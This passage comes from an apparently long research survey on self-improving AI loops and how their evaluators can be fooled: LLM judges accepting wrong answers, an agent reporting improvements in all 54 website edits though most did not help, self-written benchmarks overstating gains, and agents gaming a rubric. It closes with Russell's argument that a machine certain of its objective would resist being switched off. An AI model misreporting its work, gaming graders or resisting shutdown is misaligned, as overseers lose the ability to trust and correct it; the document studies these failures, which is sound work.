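| The same Qwen3 model | 65% | 91% |
| A Qwen3 model 3.5 times as large | 57% | 77% |
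| Meta's Llama 3.1 | 48% | 57% |
| Google's Gemma 3 | 76% | 92% |
| A panel of Qwen3, Llama and Gemma that must all agree | 44% | 55% |

Every judge became easier to fool. The panel was stricter than any single member, but less strict than three independent judges would have been. All three members accepted 581 of the wrong answers, compared with about 497 if their errors had been unrelated. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

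Chen, Zhu and Zheng express the problem as a formula. Suppose a judge gives extra credit to work that sounds plausible, and call the extra credit *b*. Let *λ* measure how far a second grader shares this bias: it is 0 if the second grader's errors are unrelated to *b*, and 1 if the second grader is the same judge used in the same way. On average, the second grader overstates the true improvement by

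*λ* × (*b* at the end − *b* at the start)

If training makes answers sound 20 points better without making them more correct, a second grader that shares half of the first grader's bias (*λ* = 0.5) will score them 10 points higher. Even a model from a different company may have a high *λ*. To measure *λ*, researchers need a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a program that checks the claimed result.

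Changing the judge's method helped more than using a different judge. Zhou first told the Qwen3 judge to recompute each answer and reject it if unsure, but it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one given, it accepted only 1.2%. The judge could solve 93% of these problems by itself, but under the first procedure seeing a finished answer swayed it, which is a failure of the influence test.

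The correction works only if the judge can solve the problem. In this experiment, the judge had an advantage because the model it was judging had to answer without reasoning. In a separate experiment on programming problems, Zhou had judges choose among 16 attempts. When a larger judge wrote its own solution first, its overestimate of the success rate fell from 38 points to 23. The smallest judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, and its overestimate grew from 59 points to 64.

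*Co-RL* (2026) describes a training method based on a similar idea. Several models learn together, and each earns rewards based on another model's predictions instead of correct answers or a judge's verdict. The method consistently improved scores on reasoning benchmarks, and in many settings it matched or beat training on correct answers. The paper also argues mathematically that models trained this way can correct errors that self-reward would reinforce. Another model's independent prediction is probably better evidence than its opinion of an answer it has already seen. But if the models make the same mistakes, they will still reward each other for them.

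### When the evidence is somewhere else

A judge can try to solve a mathematics problem, but it can't work out from a web page how many people will sign up for a service. Park and Choi asked an agent to edit a website to increase signups, and wrote a program that simulated visitors. Signups depended on the size of the page, the length of the text, the number of signup steps and whether the page had a clear prompt to join.

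The simulator ran on a network that the agent couldn't reach, and the researchers checked this at the start of every run. They compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change:

- accept it if the agent reported an improvement;
- ask a stronger model, which could read all the files, the edit and its own past verdicts, but not the number of signups;
- accept it only if signups rose.

Each version ran three times, with six proposed changes per run. All runs started at about 33 signups. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 cases, but signups fell or stayed the same in 56% of them. The table gives averages for each version.

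| Basis for the decision | Changes accepted, out of 6 | Accepted changes that did not help | Signups at the highest point | Signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| The stronger model's verdict | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The number of signups | 2.7 | 0% by design | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In every version, the agent made large improvements early, for example by shortening the signup process. It then ran out of obvious improvements and began adding things that only sounded helpful, such as customer testimonials. Without a reliable check, these additions undid part of the earlier gain.

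The stronger model accepted 40% of the changes that didn't help and rejected 38% of those that did. In one case, it approved a new banner and a list of benefits as an improvement with no drawbacks, but they made the page heavier and reduced signups by 23. The model had information showing that the page had grown, but none about how a heavier page would affect visitors.

Park and Choi then tried a task with five requirements that anyone could check by looking at the files, such as a form with an email field. The same judge accepted no useless changes, so its earlier mistakes came from missing information rather than a general inability to judge. The agent's own reports were still poor evidence, since half of the changes accepted based on them achieved nothing.

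The experiment was small, with one agent model and three runs of each version. Park and Choi acknowledge that the percentages also depend on how they programmed the visitors to behave. The difference between the two tasks is more informative than the exact percentages.

The paper also describes a real consumer website that an agent had run for about six weeks. The agent's loop approved all 57 work cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. This case had no comparison group, but it showed the same pattern.

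In one run of the experiment, the agent removed the email confirmation step for new users. Signups rose by seven, so the simulator counted the change as an improvement. The stronger model rejected the change because it would only add unverified accounts, and on a real website that rejection might well have been right. The disagreement is about what should count as a signup, which more accurate counting can't settle, so the decision belongs to the website's owner.

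### Tests written by the system under test

A system can also grade itself by writing its own tests, which are less open to persuasion than a judge because a program can run them and report the result. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having language models build agents for business tasks such as checking invoices and handling airline bookings. A simulated customer described each job in broad terms and gave details only when asked.

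In one version of the setup, the model also wrote a benchmark for the agent it was building. It kept a new version only if its benchmark score rose. Hidden tests with new data then measured the finished agent.

In 86 of 132 builds (65%), the agent reached a nearly perfect score on the model's own benchmark. In 26 of those builds, it scored at least 99% on the first attempt, so the benchmark could no longer guide improvement. The benchmarks were small, with a median of 7.5 examples. On the hidden tests, the best system scored only 59.1%, although this is a strict measure that uses the lowest of three builds' scores on each example.

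The researchers looked more closely at 24 attempted improvements by Claude Opus 4.8. In 11, the model's own score and the hidden score both changed, and in 10 of those they moved in the same direction. In another six, the model's own score rose while the hidden score stayed the same. The model's own score therefore predicted how the hidden score would move in 10 of these 17 cases.

The average gain per build was 16.9 points on the model's own benchmark and 3.2 points on the hidden tests. The self-written tests were a fair guide to whether the agent had improved, but they overstated the improvement about fivefold. This comparison makes them look more accurate than they were, because it leaves out eight builds that reached the top score immediately.

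Shared errors probably explain part of the exaggeration. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the study, uncovered only 65% of the requirements that customers had held back. A requirement that the model never asked about will probably be missing from both the agent and its tests.

The extra stage of testing and improvement didn't reliably raise scores. In the researchers' own scaffold, Claude Opus 5 scored 55.7% without it and 44.7% with it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the model scored 51.7% without the stage and 59.1% with it.

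### Improving without a task score

A self-improving system can use a score to choose which changes to keep, and people can also use the score as evidence that the final version is better. Two systems from 2026 don't use task scores to choose changes, although their designers still used outside scores as evidence.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ELITE. In each round, a coding agent looks for weaknesses in its own code and proposes seven changes. It builds each change separately from the same starting version, then reads the results and writes a new version combining the changes that fit together. It never runs the candidates on programming tasks to see which works best.

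The researchers compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a related system that estimates an agent's promise from the scores of its descendants. All three started with the same agent and the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores are averages of three runs.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
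| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 |
| ELITE without its validity checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% | – |

The two Gödel machines used the 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their search, so their scores on those tasks partly reflect adaptation to them. They improved little, if at all, on the other two benchmarks. ELITE had no benchmark to adapt to, which may be why its gains carried over better. In a single run, another variant of ELITE tested its seven candidates on SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best one. Its score there rose to 91.7%, but it did worse than standard ELITE on the other two benchmarks.

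The name "evaluation-free" is still too strong. Fixed programs check that each candidate compiles, keeps the required interfaces and changes only permitted files. They also briefly test a new version's tools and main routine before it takes over. These checks are a narrow form of evaluation, of whether the agent still runs. Without them, the average score fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

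The checks can't detect an agent that runs properly but solves fewer tasks. In one run the researchers examined in detail, the loop accepted five updates and the benchmark score rose from 60.0% to 86.7%, but two of the updates lowered it. Nobody could have known about those two drops without the benchmark, which the researchers ran afterwards.

ELITE probably succeeds because a language model already knows a lot about what makes a coding tool useful. One round combined a change that returned a command's full output with another that reported whether the command had failed. A programmer could see the value of both by reading the code. The website agent lacked this advantage because reading a page doesn't reveal how a testimonial affects signups.

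In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the model more control over the evaluation. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, carried out research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, judged the results and planned how to do better. Each plan divided the work among copies of the model. The model compared each new result with its best one so far and kept the new plan if it judged the new result better. The researchers then trained the model on the attempts it had ranked highest and repeated the whole cycle once.

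GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which had no part in the loop's decisions, compared the trained model's work with the original model's on three new tasks. Excluding ties, they preferred the trained model's work in 53.9% of judgments after one cycle and 69.9% after two. Agreement between the model's own verdicts and theirs also rose from 73% to 93%.

There is some evidence that the model also got better at planning. Lee and colleagues had the original model carry out both its own plans and those of the version trained for one cycle. The results from the trained version's plans won 64% of the comparisons. Of the studies that claim a better improver, Chen, Zhu and Zheng credit four, including this one, with fairly comparing an earlier improver with a later one.

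The outside judges are not fully independent, though. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that GPT-5.5 also wrote the research tasks. Closer agreement among language models may mean that the model has become a better judge, or that it has come to share the others' preferences.

Scores showed no clear gain on two benchmarks with executable tests, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, the average went from 37.3% to 35.2%, a change within the usual variation between runs. Both benchmarks test programming rather than open-ended research, so these results don't refute the improvement that the judges reported. Human experts could mark the same work without knowing which model produced it, to find out how much of the 69.9% reflects better research rather than more persuasive reports.

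## Evaluators that change, checked against a fixed reference

When a judge changes along with the agent, its verdicts can become less accurate, as happened when Zhou's Qwen3 model trained on its own verdicts. But a fixed judge stops being informative once every candidate passes. The Red Queen Gödel Machine is designed to avoid both problems by letting the evaluator evolve, but promoting a new version only if it beats the old one on a fixed reference, called an anchor.

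*The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) traces the name to the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Biologists borrowed it in 1973 for the idea that species must keep adapting because the species around them adapt too.

### How the search works

Each agent in the archive is a folder of code with several roles. In the paper-writing version, a writer produces research papers, a reviewer accepts or rejects them, and a meta-agent edits the folder, as in Hyperagents. The anchor is a set of 100 human-written papers with known decisions, half of them acceptances. The search then repeats four steps:

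1. The system freezes a copy of the current reviewer. Until the next checkpoint, only this copy judges the writers' papers.
2. The system either edits a promising agent to make a new one, or tests an existing agent in the role it has tested least. It tests writers with the frozen reviewer, and reviewers on the anchor.
3. At the checkpoint, it compares the frozen reviewer with its challengers, which are the other reviewers in the archive that have anchor results. The one with the best anchor score takes over. In a tie, the current reviewer stays.
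4. If a challenger wins, the system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer and recalculates its rankings. It then freezes the new reviewer.

The anchor score in step 3 is deliberately cautious, so a short lucky streak is not enough for a reviewer to win. The system first treats every level of accuracy as equally likely, then updates on the reviewer's right and wrong answers, and takes the value that the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. A reviewer with five right answers out of five gets 0.61, while one with 80 out of 100 gets 0.73.

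Checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. They are spaced further and further apart because each time the system replaces its evaluator, it must reprocess old records. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, the system reprocesses at most 16,383 records on this schedule, but could reprocess about 750,000 with a checkpoint every 100 evaluations.

### Why the old scores have to go

Suppose the first reviewer is lenient and has accepted 45 of writer A's 50 papers. Its stricter replacement would accept 30% of A's papers and 50% of those by a newer writer, B. Each writer then submits ten more papers, and the new reviewer accepts three of A's and five of B's.

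If the system keeps the old scores, A has 48 acceptances out of 60, or 80%, and B has 50%. The search will keep building on A, although the current reviewer scores B higher. If the system erases the old scores, A has 30% and B has 50%. Results that never depended on the reviewer, such as a program's test results, stay in the record.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* reports a control run without erasure. In that run, each replacement left the ranking of agents almost unchanged, with a correlation of at least 0.90, and replacements eventually stopped. With erasure, the rankings changed and did not return to the old order. The final reviewers' accuracy on the anchor was 92.9% without erasure and 95.0% with it, a difference well within the margin of error. The experiment shows that erasure lets a new reviewer redirect the search, but not that it improves the result.

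Erasure also makes scores comparable only between one checkpoint and the next. If a writer's acceptance rate falls from 80% to 40% after the evaluator is replaced, its papers may be as good as before. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that a fixed reference puts successive evaluators on a common scale, but not the work they grade. To find out whether the writers had improved, the researchers needed a separate panel of reviewers to judge every writer's papers.

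### How much a replacement can lose

Let *Q*(*e*) be the share of anchor cases that evaluator *e* judges correctly. If the system could measure *Q* exactly, each new evaluator would judge at least one more anchor case correctly than the last, so an anchor of 100 equally weighted cases would allow at most 100 replacements.

In practice the system estimates *Q*. If every estimate is within *η* of the truth, then

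*Q*(new) ≥ *Q*(old) − 2*η*

If an incumbent's true score is 0.80 and estimates can be off by up to 0.03, the system may score the incumbent as low as 0.77. A challenger must beat that estimate, but the system may overestimate it by up to 0.03, so the challenger's true score is at least 0.74.

The bound allows losses to add up over repeated replacements. After five, the floor is 0.50, which is no better than guessing on a balanced set of yes-or-no cases. But reaching that floor requires new bad luck at every checkpoint. Suppose a challenger with a true score of 0.74 wins because the system estimates it at just over 0.77. If that estimate stands, the next challenger also has to beat 0.77, so its true score is at least 0.74 too. The standard can fall further only if the system remeasures the new incumbent and lowers its estimate.

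The losses therefore can't accumulate under any one of these assumptions:

- The system never revises an evaluator's estimate. The total loss is then at most 0.06, however many replacements there are.
- The original evaluator remains a candidate. The bound compares the winner with the best candidate, so the winner's true score is never more than 0.06 below the original's.
- Every candidate judges every anchor case and always gives the same verdict on the same case. The cautious score then ranks them exactly as their true scores do, and nothing is lost.

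The second assumption seems to hold at least partly. The system's run on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, had 11 replacements but only eight different reviewers, so some displaced reviewers must have returned.

An error of 0.03 is optimistic for a small anchor. A reviewer with 80 right answers out of 100 gets a cautious score of 0.73, which is 0.07 below its actual share of 0.80. Under the paper's general formula, it takes about 5,550 trials to guarantee that the cautious score is within 0.03 of the average estimate.

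### Wearing out the anchor

The bound concerns the anchor score. Reusing an anchor can inflate that score, just as reusing a benchmark inflates an agent's. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, studied this problem for self-improving systems in general. They identify three ways for a system to promote a change that doesn't help:

- It picks the best of several candidates, which favours lucky ones.
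- It runs many rounds, which gives it many chances to make a mistake.
- Its later candidates build on earlier results from the same test, so they can come to fit that test's peculiarities.

Standard statistical corrections deal with the first two causes but not the third, because they assume that nobody used the test to design the candidates.

Their remedy, REUSE, tells the part of the system that proposes changes only which candidate won, if any, and gives it no scores. Information about the test can then reach later candidates only through the sequence of decisions, and the number of possible sequences is limited. REUSE divides an overall error allowance *α* among all the comparisons that any sequence could lead to. In round *t*, after *p* promotions and with *K* candidates per round, each comparison gets

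*δ* = *α* / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × *C*(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*<sup>*p*+1</sup>]

where *C*(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had a promotion. With *α* = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the whole run is a real improvement. This holds only if the test is a random sample of the relevant tasks and played no part in the system's development.

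The drawback is that the standard of proof rises quickly. Suppose each round has eight candidates and half of each allowance goes to testing whether the candidate is better. A case is disputed if only one of the two systems gets it right. A candidate that loses no disputed cases must win at least 11 in the first round and at least 30 in the tenth, after two promotions.

In a 200-round experiment, a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest cover. None of the promotions under REUSE were false, compared with up to 20.7% under other methods. The final program under REUSE performed within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

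Those tests had 2,000 or 10,000 cases, while the Red Queen Gödel Machine's paper and proof anchors have 100. If two reviewers disagree on only 20 of 100 papers, no result could satisfy REUSE in that tenth round. The Red Queen Gödel Machine has no comparable correction. It hides the anchor results from the meta-agent but uses them to choose which agents to develop further, so the search can still adapt to the anchor. The researchers therefore kept a third set of examples for final testing.

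### Results in coding

The researchers compared the system with a modified version of Hyperagents that used the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search and fixed evaluators. The table shows the best agent from each search.

| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Held-out tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot | Held-out tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Paper writing | Papers accepted by a panel of four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
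| Proof writing | Average mark out of 7 from three AI graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

DeepSWE's tasks already come with tests, so the evolving reviewer provided a second assessment of each patch, or proposed code change. The held-out set has only 28 tasks, so the scores of 82.1% and 75.0% at low reasoning effort correspond to 23 and 21 tasks. The gap was also two tasks at medium effort, and one at high effort. The search with the evolving reviewer used 587 million tokens to reach its best coder, compared with 429 million for the other search.

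The reviewer's verdicts probably did not cause the improvement. The system found its best coder after the third of the 11 replacements, and every reviewer before the final one accepted at least 80% of the patches that failed their tests, so the verdicts contained very little information at that stage. The reviewer may have helped in another way, because it shares much of its code with the coder and an edit meant for one could have helped the other. Every code change in the winning coder's ancestry was to the reviewer or to the coder's working instructions.

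The final reviewer had by far the highest anchor score and was the only one that could tell failing patches from passing ones. It accepted 21% of the failing patches and 35% of the passing ones, so it also rejected most of the correct work. On this task, higher anchor scores eventually led to a more discerning reviewer, but several replacements that raised the score barely changed the verdicts.

### Results in paper writing

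The search found the writer with the 40.5% acceptance rate after using about five times as many tokens as the fixed-evaluator search used to find its best writer. At nearly equal token use, the rate was 38.8%, so the longer search added only 1.7 percentage points.

One of the four reviewers came from the evolving system. Without it, the rates are 43.7% and 25.7%, so the system's own reviewer doesn't explain the advantage. But all the reviewers were language models, which often make the same errors when judging. The result shows that the evolved writers are better at satisfying a variety of AI reviewers, but they may or may not write better research papers.

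The strongest argument for replacing the evaluator comes from a run with a cheaper model in which the reviewer stayed fixed. By the end, that reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although half of the conference decisions in the anchor are rejections. A reviewer that accepts everything can no longer guide the search. The fixed reviewer judged 78% of the anchor papers correctly, compared with 95% for the reviewer from the full system.

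### A reviewer equally strict on human and AI papers

The fixed-evaluator search produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The anchor couldn't correct this because it contains no AI-written papers.

The designers therefore added an adversarial pool. When a new reviewer takes over, the system collects the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted, and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. The score becomes

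*Q*<sub>P</sub> = ½ × (accepted anchor papers judged correctly) + ¼ × (rejected anchor papers judged correctly) + ¼ × (pool papers rejected)

where each term is a share between 0 and 1. A reviewer that rejects everything scores only 0.5. One that gets 80% of each kind of anchor paper right and rejects 70% of the pool scores 0.775.

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29–31% of AI-written ones. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced and 88% for the one from the fixed-evaluator search. It accepted the two groups at similar rates partly because it was harsher on human papers, half of which had been good enough for acceptance.

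Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are about equally good, and nobody has measured whether they are. Every AI-written paper in the pool also counts as a mistake by the old reviewer. If some of those papers deserved acceptance, the system rewards new reviewers for wrongly rejecting them.

The pool also weakens the replacement bound, because the objective now changes whenever the pool does. The pool counts for a quarter of the score, so changing it can move a reviewer's score by up to 0.25. For an incumbent at 0.80 with an estimation error of 0.03, the bound then guarantees only that its successor scores at least 0.49. The other three-quarters of the score come from the fixed anchor, so they can't drift in this way.

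### Results in proof writing

For proofs, the anchor is a set of solutions to Olympiad problems marked by human graders. The evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7 on 20 new problems, compared with 4.07 for a system that people had built specially for such problems and that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

One of the three graders on this panel had evolved alongside the prover. Without that grader, the evolved prover scores 4.03 and the human-built one 4.08. The averages imply that the evolved grader gave about 4.9 to the evolved prover and about 4.05 to the human-built one. It may have detected real strengths that the other two missed, since it also matched human marks more closely than they did. Or the prover may have learned to write proofs that this grader overrates. Human marks on these proofs would settle the question, but the researchers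 didn't collect any.

Matching a specialised system is still a good result for a search that started from a one-line instruction. The two independent graders also scored the evolved prover higher than the one from the fixed-evaluator search, 4.03 to 3.60. With 20 problems, though, neither comparison is precise.

The full system both improves a grader and uses it to direct the search. Another experiment, again with a cheaper model, separated these two functions. The table shows each grader's agreement with human marks on 548 proofs and the average mark of the best prover from the same run.

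| Version | Agreement with human marks | Prover's mark out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 67.3% | 3.60 |
| Grader evolves but never takes charge, no adversarial pool | 65.7% | 3.05 |
| Grader evolves and takes charge, no adversarial pool | 58.8% | 3.14 |

The grader improved almost as much when it never replaced the judge. A designer who wants only a better grader can therefore evolve one against human marks without changing the rest of the search. The prover got its highest marks in the full system, but each mark is uncertain by about a point either way, so the experiment doesn't establish that replacing the judge produces better proofs.

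### An anchor of ten examples

Human marks on hundreds of proofs are expensive, and many organisations have nothing similar for their own tasks. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a much smaller anchor works. Their system, Double Ratchet, evolves an agent's skills together with the metric that scores them. The metric combines small detectors that each look for one kind of fault, so a person can read it and see why an output lost marks.

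The metric learns to agree with just ten reference examples. If each example has a yes-or-no label, a metric that guesses at random matches all ten about once in 1,024 tries, so a search through 5,000 such metrics would produce about five perfect scores by luck. To guard against this, Double Ratchet favours metrics that fit the consensus on unlabelled outputs and checks the result on a second anchor that the metric has no access to.

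The researchers ran the same skill-improvement loop on programming, database queries and report writing, once with the evolved metric and once with the best scoring available, which was either the true answers or an established rubric. On held-out tasks, the evolved metric produced 88–110% of the improvement that the best available scoring did.

When the researchers removed the safeguards that tied the metric to its anchor, the metric collapsed into a detector that no longer measured anything useful. Removing the rules for creating and retiring detectors did not have this effect, so the anchor was the essential part, even though it contained only ten examples.

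But the anchor inside the loop was not sufficient, and the system also needed a check from outside. In report writing, the agent developed skills that gamed the rubric despite the anchor. An independent judge exposed the problem, and adding one detector fixed it. Afterwards, a judge that knew the task preferred the evolved reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference.

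### Evolving a grader without labels

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) uses no fixed reference during improvement. It revises a grader in odd-numbered rounds and a solver, the agent that does the tasks, in even-numbered ones. A separate update agent writes each revision after reading the grader's reports, the solver's files and the history of earlier changes, but it receives no correct answers. To prevent sudden changes, DUET limits the number of edits per round and lowers that limit over time.

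Both the solver and the grader improved on four benchmarks, including spreadsheet editing and question answering. The solver also did better than solvers from two methods with fixed graders, even when those methods used the benchmark's own reference evaluator.

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues used labelled examples only to decide when to stop and which version to keep. This is still an external criterion, but it is applied at the end rather than to every change of grader. They report comparable results from another version, in which they fixed the number of rounds in advance and used no labels for either decision.

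DUET is therefore a counterexample to the claim that an evolving evaluator always needs an anchor. Its tasks may explain part of the difference from Double Ratchet. An update agent can open a spreadsheet and see that a column is empty, whatever the grader reported, so the files limit how far the grader can drift. A report or a research paper would be harder to check this way. The researchers also needed labelled tests to discover that the grader had improved. Without them, a DUET run that worked would look much like Zhou's experiment, in which the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy.

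### Criterion or instrument

The Red Queen Gödel Machine and Double Ratchet both rewrite their evaluators, but their designers fixed three things that neither system can rewrite.

| Fixed part | Red Queen Gödel Machine | Double Ratchet |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Human decisions on papers, human marks on proofs, or patches with known results | Ten reference examples and a second set that the metric never reads |
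| Scoring harness | The code that tests evaluators on the anchor | The code that measures agreement with the anchor |
| Replacement rule | The best cautious anchor score wins, and ties keep the incumbent | A metric must satisfy the safeguards that tie it to the anchor |

An instrument is whatever applies a criterion. A shop that buys a more accurate scale has changed its instrument, but not what a kilogram is. When an old evaluator and a new one disagree about a case, we can tell whether the instrument or the criterion has changed by looking at what settles the disagreement. If something fixed settles it, only the instrument has changed.

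On papers like those in the anchor, the human decisions determine what counts as a good paper, even though the evolved reviewers appear to use new standards. The first reviewer was told only to review the paper for a leading conference. The adversarial reviewer's instructions require a clear new contribution, sound methods, a comparison with earlier work and evidence for every claim. The system wrote that definition of a good paper, but the definition survived because its verdicts scored well against the human decisions, and a different definition with a better score would have replaced it.

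The anchor is much less useful for judging work unlike the papers in it. Two of the evolved reviewers were each right about 84% of the held-out human papers. Reviewers that do equally well on human papers can still disagree about AI-written ones, and the anchor contains no case that would show which is right. The reviewer in charge determines which writers survive, so it is in effect the criterion for those papers, and replacing it changes the criterion. The problem is likely to grow as agents improve, because their work will look less and less like the examples people marked.

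The adversarial pool changes the criterion more explicitly, since rejecting certain papers now counts as success in itself. People decided that the pool should exist and count for a quarter of the score, while the system only supplies the papers. If the meta-agent could set that weight, it would directly influence what counts as a good reviewer.

The anchor also limits what the evaluators can become. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* acknowledges that evaluators can drift if the anchor is poor, and that a good anchor confines them to distinctions people have already drawn. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *who evaluates the evaluator*, propose adding further objectives, with the anchor "demoted from target to guardrail". For example, a designer might admit any reviewer that gets at least 80% of the anchor right, then choose among those reviewers by some other measure. The anchor would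 still exclude bad reviewers, but someone would have to justify the other measure without relying on the anchor.

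## Arguments against a fixed objective

Critics object to fixed objectives for reasons other than the limits of a fixed anchor. These objections have different targets because an objective can be fixed in three ways: its content may never change, the agent may be certain that it has the right objective, or people outside the agent may be the only ones who can change it.

A loop that runs `score.py` on another machine evaluates the agent externally, but the programmer may still rewrite the script every week, and the agent may doubt that the script measures anything worthwhile.

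### When aiming at the goal gets in the way

Reaching an ambitious goal often takes intermediate steps that look nothing like the goal. Those steps score poorly on a measure of closeness to the goal, so a search that follows the score can get stuck. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare this to a woven finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart tightens the trap. To free them, you first have to push them together, which seems like moving away from the goal.

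Experiments tested the idea on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm made new networks by altering and combining earlier ones. In the goal-directed version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal, so one that finished in a dead end beside the goal scored higher than one that finished halfway along the correct route.

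The other version, novelty search, ignored the distance to the goal and rewarded a robot for finishing where few others had. Its score was

*ρ*(*x*) = [dist(*x*, *μ*<sub>1</sub>) + … + dist(*x*, *μ*<sub>k</sub>)] / *k*

Here *x* is the robot's final position, and *μ*<sub>1</sub> to *μ*<sub>k</sub> are the *k* nearest final positions of other robots, drawn from a pool that includes an archive of earlier positions that were unusual at the time. The distance is squared, so with *k* = 2, a robot that finishes 3 and 5 units from its nearest neighbours scores (9 + 25)/2 = 17. A robot that finishes in a corner close to many others scores close to zero, even if the corner is next to the goal.

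The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Goal-directed search | Novelty search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, goal-directed search needed 56,334 evaluations on average and novelty search needed 18,274. In the hard maze, goal-directed search did no better than choosing parents at random. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a similar pattern. In its most deceptive maze, goal-directed search failed in all 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48.

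The last row of the table shows the method's main weakness. Without the outer walls, a robot could wander outside and finish somewhere new every time without learning anything about mazes. Novelty is a useful guide only where there are few trivial ways to be different.

*Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, including Lehman, 2026) extends the argument from robots to AI research. It borrows the biological term "exaptation", in which a trait that evolved for one function later becomes important for another, as when bones from the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. Graphics chips, designed for drawing images, later made it practical to train large neural networks. Around 2000, a rival method, the support vector machine, looked stronger than neural networks on the benchmarks of the day, and many researchers moved to it. Neural networks recovered because some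 people kept working on them.

People can find a new use for an unpromising idea only if it survives long enough, and judging a whole field by one benchmark makes that harder. A self-improvement loop that deletes every lower-scoring version has the same problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoided it by keeping lower-scoring versions in an archive while still using the benchmark, so the argument supports keeping such versions at least as well as it supports abandoning the objective.

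### Someone still chooses what counts as new

Novelty search still relied on human judgement. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its final position because they knew the task was to reach a particular place. They write that the measure of novelty "must be fitted to the domain".

Their other experiments show how much this choice matters. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. The search treated two robots as the same if they were equally far from the goal, even if they were on opposite sides of the maze. A coarse description did less damage. With a grid that divided the maze into only 16 areas, novelty search still found solutions, though it took 117,107 evaluations on average instead of 35,109.

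The goal no longer guided the search, but it still defined success. The program checked whether each robot had reached the goal so that the search could stop once one had.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make a more ambitious case. They argue that an AI system can't exceed human abilities across the board unless it keeps making discoveries, as science does, and that training on a fixed collection of data is unlikely to produce this ability. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its successive products both novel and learnable. Let *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting product number *T* after seeing the first *t* products. The definition has two conditions:

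- Novelty: for any fixed *t*, there is always a later product that the observer predicts less well, on average.
- Learnability: for any fixed *T*, the average error falls as the observer sees more of the earlier products.

Suppose an engineer has studied ten aircraft designs from such a system. She predicts the 20th design with an error of 4 and the 30th with an error of 6, so the designs are becoming more novel to her. After she studies five more, her error on the 20th falls to 3, so she is learning. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because once she knows that it is static, there is nothing more to discover. While it trained, the Go-playing program AlphaGo met both conditions for human experts, because it kept finding strategies that they didn't expect but could learn from.

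A footnote to the definition gives considerable support to the case for a fixed objective, because it requires the observer to choose the error measure in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could discard the system's products, substitute some of its own and declare the system open-ended. The engineer must keep measuring surprise the same way, even as she learns and different things surprise her.

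The footnote is only about when the definition makes sense, so it doesn't prove that every useful search needs a fixed standard. People's interests change, and a research programme can be valuable for reasons that nobody would have accepted when it began. But somebody eventually has to judge whether it is valuable. Novelty and learnability aren't enough to decide this, because a system that invented ever more ingenious computer viruses could satisfy both conditions.

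### A machine that is certain of its objective

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects to something else. In what Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the "standard model" of AI, people give a machine a fixed, known objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell's case against building powerful machines this way comes down to three claims:

1. Outside a laboratory or a game, people can't state what they want completely and correctly.
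2. A capable machine pursues the objective they stated, at the expense of whatever they left out.
3. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it, because a machine that is switched off achieves nothing.

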